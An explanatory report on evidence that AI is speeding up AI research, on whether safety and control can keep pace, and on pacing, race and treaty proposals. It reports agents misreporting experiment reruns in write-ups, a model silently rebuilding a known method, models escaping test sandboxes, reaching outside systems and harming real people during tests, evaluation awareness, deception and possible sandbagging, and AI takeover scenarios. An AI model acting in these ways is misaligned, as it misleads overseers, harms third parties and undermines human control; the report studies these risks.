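| All research tasks of two to four hours | 46% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

These figures look much worse than METR's. On METR's tasks, public models succeed about half the time on work that takes 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on work that takes two to four hours. The two studies used different models and different definitions of success, but most of the gap probably exists because real tasks are messier than test questions, with vague instructions, old code that nobody fully understands and colleagues who want something slightly different. If so, two to four hours is probably the better guide, for now, to how much research an agent can take over.

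The rise from 23% to 46% may understate the improvement, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and probably hand over harder ones as the agents get better. Help on this scale is also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

### Choosing what to do next

Research also requires deciding which experiment is worth running. To test this, Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the human's choice or the model's was better. It rated the model's choice better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

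It is not very hard to beat people at the moments when they made a mistake. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been good, the model won only about 20% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% still matters, since both models were tested on the same moments, but it does not show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents ran an entire project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model could achieve if it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring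 rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which seriously limits its practical use.

Epoch AI got a much less impressive result when it asked agents for a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test built around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, were each given 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, test them and beat a strong existing method.

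On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. Adjusted for the extra time, the figure was 15%. The method also seemed to be a copy of earlier ones. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. When they got stuck, both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by luck. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left its own reruns out altogether.

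Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 began to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. So the models had trouble making a known idea work, as well as finding the idea in the first place.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, because Epoch chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and most human researchers probably would not have discovered it with 3,000 GPU-hours either. The comparison also covers only one method. But the misleading write-ups would be a problem even if the ideas were good, because people would have to check everything, which would take up much of the time that AI was supposed to save.

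The agents in Epoch's test could write the code and run the experiments, but they did not come up with an idea that was both new and useful. METR's request for new tests of AI also produced no such idea.

Anthropic responds that AI may not need good judgment to speed up research a lot. It argues that new ideas on the scale of the transformer are years apart and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people only have to choose the direction, each person can oversee far more work. That is plausible, but the people choosing the direction can become a bottleneck. Anthropic has already found that its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

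### Twice as fast

METR tried to measure how fast a company's models are improving, which none of these studies does. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay them but gave them free use of its models. METR did not test Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

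METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR team agreed with this estimate. They said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

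| How METR measured the change | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the same scores | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method affects the result more, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean that progress has barely sped up, while 2.9 would mean that a year now brings nearly three years of progress at the earlier pace.

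METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case the company has accelerated less than it appears to have. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once when Mythos arrived and otherwise kept the same pace. He writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for that view. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well.

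METR is confident that the company's acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used to train its models. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the top of the range suggested by an eightfold increase in code, but both numbers involve so much guesswork that the agreement may be luck.

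Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason if AI is dangerous, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that a member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and had turned it down.

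### The August report

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public three months earlier. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, the company added that the speedup could plausibly have exceeded 2, but that its estimate of slightly under 2 was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

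A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company can cross the threshold by observing such a pace or by expecting one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

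The estimate's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be on either side of 2, and the argument over 1.97 is about who should get the benefit of the doubt. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concludes from her own reading of METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues all now expect that in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down, there will be an AI system so good that a company would rather keep it than its entire human research staff. Before METR's report, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this a 50% chance before 2029.

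### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

People who cite these studies often conflate three claims. The first is that AI helps with AI research, which is now beyond serious doubt. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and when OpenAI's agents are given tasks that would take a person an afternoon, they finish nearly half.

That help has probably also sped up research, but the evidence for this is much weaker. It comes mainly from one company and from tasks with clear answers, and METR's figure of 80% is a judgment about causes, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI says that its researchers broadly share the impression that agents are speeding up research, but that overall progress probably won't keep up with its figures for code and experiments.

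Nobody has shown that the speed-up is self-reinforcing. For that to happen, the better models that AI helps to build must speed up research further, by enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. METR compared only two periods, which is too few to show whether the pace is still rising. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20. That change is consistent with both a one-time speed-up, where next year's gain would be about 20 again, and a self-reinforcing one, where the next gains might be 30 and then 50.

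Something else could also have caused the change. An earlier study by Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently caused by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A new technique like that can speed up progress for a while even if people invent it without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The lack of an obvious bottleneck makes a loop more plausible but is not a measurement of one.

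To detect a loop, researchers would have to follow at least three generations of models and record how long each equal gain in capability took, after adjusting for extra chips and staff. If the times kept shrinking because of AI's help, AI progress would be speeding itself up. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests a more direct test, because it depends on how much each one-point gain in capability raises the productivity of AI research. A company could measure this by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and the previous model to the rest, then comparing their progress with the same number of chips. It would have to repeat the comparison with each new model to see whether the figure was rising toward the 15% needed for a self-sustaining loop. It would also have to persuade half of its researchers to work without the best model, and METR had trouble finding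 developers who would do that for $50 an hour.

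## Can control keep up with capability?

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. This would be less worrying if people were also learning to control them twice as fast. Faster progress leaves people less time to find out what an AI system is like and fix any problems they find, even though it doesn't make the system more hostile.

### How speed makes control harder

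Developers learn to control AI largely by building a model, seeing how it misbehaves and training the next one differently. Suppose each round takes four months. If AI takes two years to go from harmless to dangerous, developers get six rounds of practice. If it takes six months, they get only one, and what they learn from it has to work on a system that could do real damage.

Fast capability growth also shortens the time between a warning and the harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude gained access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company discovered a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. At the rate METR measured,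 the length of task that AI can complete nearly quadruples in those seven or so months, so a company that discovers its mistakes that late is learning about much weaker systems than the ones it now runs.

Some control work can't go much faster because people have to do it. In August, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident of its own in which agents went beyond their task and took actions against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that the institute could resume most of its testing. That was quick for a government, but AI companies kept improving their models in the meantime.

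Lawmakers are even slower. Amodei compares them to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. He points out that in the past four years (the length of one American presidential term), AI has gone from hardly being able to program to writing most of the leading companies' code.

Governments have also tended to think about testing AI before its release, as they do with medicines. The AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing the models. A test before release would come too late if a system escaped during training. The institute wants to help companies develop better practices for this stage, but it isn't trying to make those practices compulsory.

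### Using AI to make AI safe

AI can speed up safety research too. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person spending five minutes on each of those transcripts would need nearly 400 years of full-time work.

But safety doesn't catch up if AI speeds up safety and capability research equally. Suppose that at today's pace, dangerous capability is three years away and adequate safety is six. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, the danger arrives after nine months and the safety after eighteen. The danger still comes first, and people have nine months instead of three years to decide what to do about it.

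If everyone could agree not to build the dangerous system until the safety methods were ready, they would have to wait nine months instead of three years. A shorter pause is easier to keep to, but people would also have much less time to agree on it.

For safety to arrive first in this example, AI has to speed up safety research more than twice as much as capability research:

| Capability research | Safety research | Dangerous capability arrives | Adequate safety arrives |
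| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's pace | Today's pace | 36 months | 72 months |
| 4 times as fast | 4 times as fast | 9 months | 18 months |
| 4 times as fast | 8 times as fast | 9 months | 9 months |
| 4 times as fast | 12 times as fast | 9 months | 6 months |
| 2 times as fast | 6 times as fast | 18 months | 12 months |

Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes AI can speed up all of the safety work. Suppose one of the six years is work AI can't speed up, such as passing laws or waiting to see how a system behaves in ordinary use. The safety work would then take at least 12 months, however fast the rest went, and the danger would still arrive after nine. The safety work could finish first only if capability research slowed down.

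AI may help safety research less than it helps capability research. AI does best on tasks with a clear score, and much capability research has one, such as how fast a training program runs, but nobody has a score for whether a system would turn on people if it could get away with it. Some safety work is easy to check, such as searching transcripts for attempts to reach the internet, but AI is still weak at the judgment needed to decide whether a reassuring result means that a system is safe.

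On the other hand, companies can choose how to divide their AI research agents between safety and capability. Suppose a company devotes 10% of them to safety and 90% to capability. Moving to 40% safety and 60% capability would quadruple the work on safety and cut the work on capability by a third. If safety research has been short of workers, the extra work could more than make up for AI being worse at safety research.

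The company would also have to trust the agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats deliberate underperformance by a model as a danger in its own right. A model that did this in safety research could leave its developers with methods that didn't work. They would have to check the results themselves or use another AI they trusted, but finding an AI they can trust is the problem they are trying to solve.

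### Where alignment stands

In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. In November the company gave the same rating to that model's successor, Mythos 5.2.

The August report argues that the risk is low partly because Anthropic's experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment in the current ones unlikely. This reasoning is sensible while each model resembles the last, but it becomes less convincing as the jumps between models get bigger. The report itself lists possible sudden changes with scale among its limitations. Faster progress therefore makes it harder to know whether a model is safe, even if it is.

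The tests of Mythos 5.2 look good at first. Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, or closed test environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Only about 4% of cases therefore show how the model behaves when that possibility doesn't come up.

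This doesn't mean that the model was faking good behavior in the other 96, because it could consider the possibility of a test without believing it. A model that suspected a test everywhere would also have the same reason to behave well in real work. The danger would come from a model that could reliably tell tests from real work.

Anthropic also looked for signs of this inside the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined each transcript from a set of behavioral tests, and a judge scored how far awareness of the test had shaped what the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports that awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, and complains that Anthropic barely estimates how the model's behavior changed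 as a result.

Test results are harder to trust when a model recognizes the test, because the effect could go either way. The model might behave better than usual, which would make the results too reassuring. It might also do things it would consider wrong in real life, which can be dangerous if it mistakes a real setting for a test. In the four incidents Anthropic disclosed, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

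Researchers also disagree about how well alignment training works. Pessimists argue that good behavior in training may not carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues report some evidence against this from experiments on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Giving advice is different from acting, so the model seems to have learned something more general than how to pass the test. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

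When the researchers instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test scores improved but its results in separate audits did not. A company that trained its models this way could easily think it had solved the problem when it had only hidden it.

Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that in his team's experience, attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found, because some kinds of training can carry over even if most do not. Developers can learn which kinds do by testing models in many harmless situations. But they can't run the most important test, which is to give a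 model a real chance to take over and see what it does.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

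This shows that testing can work and that a company will sometimes give up a release because of the results. It also shows that alignment doesn't reliably improve with capability. OpenAI caught the problem in a model whose misbehavior was visible, and nobody knows how many problems its tests would miss in a model that was better at recognizing when it was being tested.

The AI Security Institute says that alignment "is not solved" and that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. If that is right, the tools for controlling AI are getting worse as people need them more.

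### Amodei's plan for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that slowing AI would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Trying to solve alignment by studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in interesting ways, so researchers could put extra time to good use. He thinks another year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

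He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination might otherwise be illegal. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

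In the second part, published on November 30, Amodei outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of new models and let outside evaluators in to test them. The government could block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model. The law would also set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

The most original part of Amodei's proposal is the speed limit, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The limit is meant to draw a line between two uses of AI. AI companies have used AI for years to do routine work such as writing code to filter data, and Amodei doesn't want to ban that. But an AI could also build its successor, which would build another, with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks this may soon be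 possible and that no company should do it. METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

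### How much time this would gain

The AI Futures Project put these measures into its computer model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is delaying one training run, and its researchers can use the time to find better methods for when the run begins. (Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.)

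Repeated waiting periods have a larger effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how much they would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining six weeks later, once | Dangerous capabilities (Lifland) | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks |
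| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days |

Superintelligence is delayed by more than one waiting period because each new model has its own. But the total delay is much shorter than the sum of those periods, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

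Amodei wanted an extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining one year would require a wait of nearly six months for every model. The wait would probably need to be longer, because in the estimates above each extra day of waiting adds less delay than the last.

These numbers aren't independent, since they all come from one model, which depends on many guesses about how AI research works. Its makers also want a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Still, the main result doesn't depend on the details. A company that keeps doing research while it delays a training run will lose much less than six weeks.

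A delay can be useful even if it barely postpones the danger. In the example where dangerous capability arrives after nine months and safety after eighteen, achieving safety sooner could also close the gap. Fixing 18,000 security issues may improve safety more than two or three extra days would, although nobody outside Anthropic can tell how serious those issues were.

Häggström wants AI development to stop and thinks Amodei's proposal would barely slow it. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changes the 50 to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. With a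 14-day wait for each generation, the waits would total 84 days.

Lifland is more positive about waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. So he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing to China.

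The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. If careful work for a year or two would solve it, Amodei's plan is roughly right but needs longer waits. If it would take ten years, an American slowdown could not last long enough, because China would catch up first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far from adequate for superintelligence.

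There may not be a year or two left to gain. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in November that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

### Why rivals race toward a disaster

Many people at AI companies want to slow down, but every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' open letter from July, which now has 1,386 signatures. The letter also says the world lacks the technical and legal tools for slowing down together.

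Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to explain how this pressure could outweigh even the fear of extinction. In the model, two rivals race to deploy an extremely powerful AI, and the first to succeed wins nearly everything. If the AI is misaligned, both suffer the same catastrophe, no matter who deployed it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Deploying costs 10, and the winner's prize is worth 100. The AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which case nobody gets the prize and each side loses *D*. Each side is sure that if it waits, its rival will deploy.

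- Expected result of deploying first: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × *D* − 10
- Expected result of waiting: −0.5 × *D*

The loss from the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Deploying is always better by 40:

| Size of the catastrophe (*D*) | Deploy first | Wait while the rival deploys | Advantage of deploying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
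| 1,000 | −460 | −500 | 40 |
| 10,000 | −4,960 | −5,000 | 40 |

If neither side deployed, both would get 0, which is far better than −460. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rivals deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A bigger catastrophe makes this region larger, because rivals then expect to lose from more races but still have no reason to stop.

Tan concludes that warning shots won't stop the race either. A disaster short of extinction might convince both sides that the danger was real, but each would still think the other was about to win. That conclusion contradicts the idea that people would stop at a checkpoint once they saw the danger growing. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. After the summer's incidents, the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace, but so far Anthropic's own slowdown amounts to a few weeks.

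Tan suggests sharing the prize and making whoever deploys a misaligned AI legally liable for the damage. In the example, if the winner had to give the loser 40 of the 100, deploying first would have the same expected result as waiting, −480, so nobody would have a reason to hurry. In Tan's model, the liability has to be at least twice *D*, the combined loss to both sides.

Nobody could collect damages after an extinction. Tan replies that developers can't know beforehand whether a failure would kill everyone or only do terrible damage, so the prospect of paying for terrible damage would deter them from risking either. That may be true up to a point, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and any disaster on this scale would cost many times that. Amodei's proposal is weaker than Tan's. He would keep existing law, under which companies pay for harm if they failed to take reasonable care.

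The model's conclusion depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy regardless of what you do. Tan cites another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which both sides can still choose whether to race. If the expected harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes stable, because neither side gains by breaking it. Tan thinks this second model describes the situation before a race starts, and that once the race is under way, each side has to assume the other will continue.

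The catastrophe also stops canceling out if racing makes it more likely. Suppose the rival in the example would work more carefully without pressure, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 45%. With *D* at 1,000, waiting would give −450, slightly better than the −460 from deploying first. The larger the catastrophe, the stronger the reason to wait. Someone who thinks their own AI would be safer than their rival's can use the same reasoning to justify going first, as Anthropic more or less does.

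So it matters whether China is racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They warn that an American rush could provoke the race it is meant to win. They also warn that the United States might lose, that the race might start a war, and that the winner might lose control of the AI.

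Some analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, the prize for being first and the pressure to race would both be smaller than in Tan's model. The US and Chinese governments have also begun to talk. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### An agreement to stop

Members of MIRI's governance team have drafted a treaty that would halt progress toward superintelligence everywhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to show what the prohibition in the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* could look like in practice. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another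 country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The two countries would therefore lead a coalition and try to bring in everyone else. An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would restrict new AI models according to the number of calculations used in training:

| Calculations used to train a new model | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
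| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, four times the agreement's upper limit. People could still use AI models that already existed.

To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to these facilities until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitors for the chips. Monitoring chips is practical because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which only a few companies can make.

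Limits on chips wouldn't be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer calculations. If training became ten times as efficient every year, which was the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> calculations two years from now could match one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> today. So the agreement would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the rules harder to enforce. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers, among other methods. The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a new training method is easier to hide than a data center that uses as much electricity as a town.

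Countries that refused to join could face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence if necessary. Scher and colleagues don't pretend that any of this would be cheap. They list these costs:

- The world would go without some beneficial AI.
- The United States would give up its lead.
- Inspections might leak sensitive information.
- AI companies and financial markets would lose money.
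- Some governments might find new ways to abuse their power, though Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse in this respect.

The halt could last for decades. It would remove the danger that AI speeds up capability faster than safety, but also much of the help that better AI could give safety research. In the example with adequate safety six years away at today's pace, a halt might mean waiting something like the full six years instead of eighteen months. The longer wait would be a serious loss if the halt was unnecessary, but minor compared with extinction if that was the alternative.

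Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. They thought their rules would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but might become less effective as AI improved, so they want governments to have a plan ready in advance. Such treaties take a long time. Countries began signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, but it didn't come into force until March 1970, and two nuclear powers, China and France, didn't join until 1992.

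## How much risk could the benefits justify?

A halt that lasted decades would lead to more deaths if AI could have cured diseases in the meantime. Whether the halt would still be justified depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone and how good it would be otherwise. Some economists and philosophers compare the two by calculating a break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which building the system and not building it have equal expected value. (An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.) If the actual risk is lower than the break-even risk, building the system has the higher expected value.

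These researchers give answers ranging from about one in 100,000 to 97%. They all ask what risk would be acceptable, not how safe AI is. They disagree mostly because they put different values on wealth and on extra years of life.

### Gambling for wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can stop running it whenever they like, and Jones asks when they should.

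Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* (delta) the yearly chance of extinction, and *u(c)* the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from a year of consuming *c*. Being dead counts as zero. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors stay at the new level of consumption forever. After *T* years' worth of AI, consumption has risen from *c*<sub>0</sub> to *c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>, and the chance that anyone is alive is *e*<sup>−*δT*</sup>. Expected well-being is proportional to

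*e*<sup>−*δT*</sup> × *u*(*c*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>)

One more year of AI puts *δ* × *u(c)* at risk. It gains *g* × *c* × *u′(c)*, where *u′(c)* is the well-being from one more unit of consumption. People should stop when the two are equal, which is when

*u(c)* ÷ (*c* × *u′(c)*) = *g* ÷ *δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 there and the average person consumes about $40,000. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. Since 6 is less than 10, the AI is worth running at first. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra money, and they should stop running the AI when the left side reaches 10. If the AI were twice as dangerous, the right side would be 5, which is already less than 6, so nobody should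 ever turn it on.

How long the value of a year of life takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises by 4 once consumption has grown by a factor of *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 55. That takes 40 years, during which the cumulative chance of extinction reaches 33%.

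Economists use a number called gamma (*γ*) to describe how fast the returns to consumption diminish. Gamma is 1 for logarithmic utility. When it is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before, and the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. That value reaches 10 when people are just 57% richer.

| Gamma | Years of running the AI | Consumption compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
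| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Economists often use values of gamma above 1, and Jones finds the implications of lower values unappealing. If an AI could deliver infinite wealth, a planner with a gamma of 1 or less would accept any risk short of certain extinction. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are not very risk-averse, which might help explain why some people who run AI companies accept odds that horrify others.

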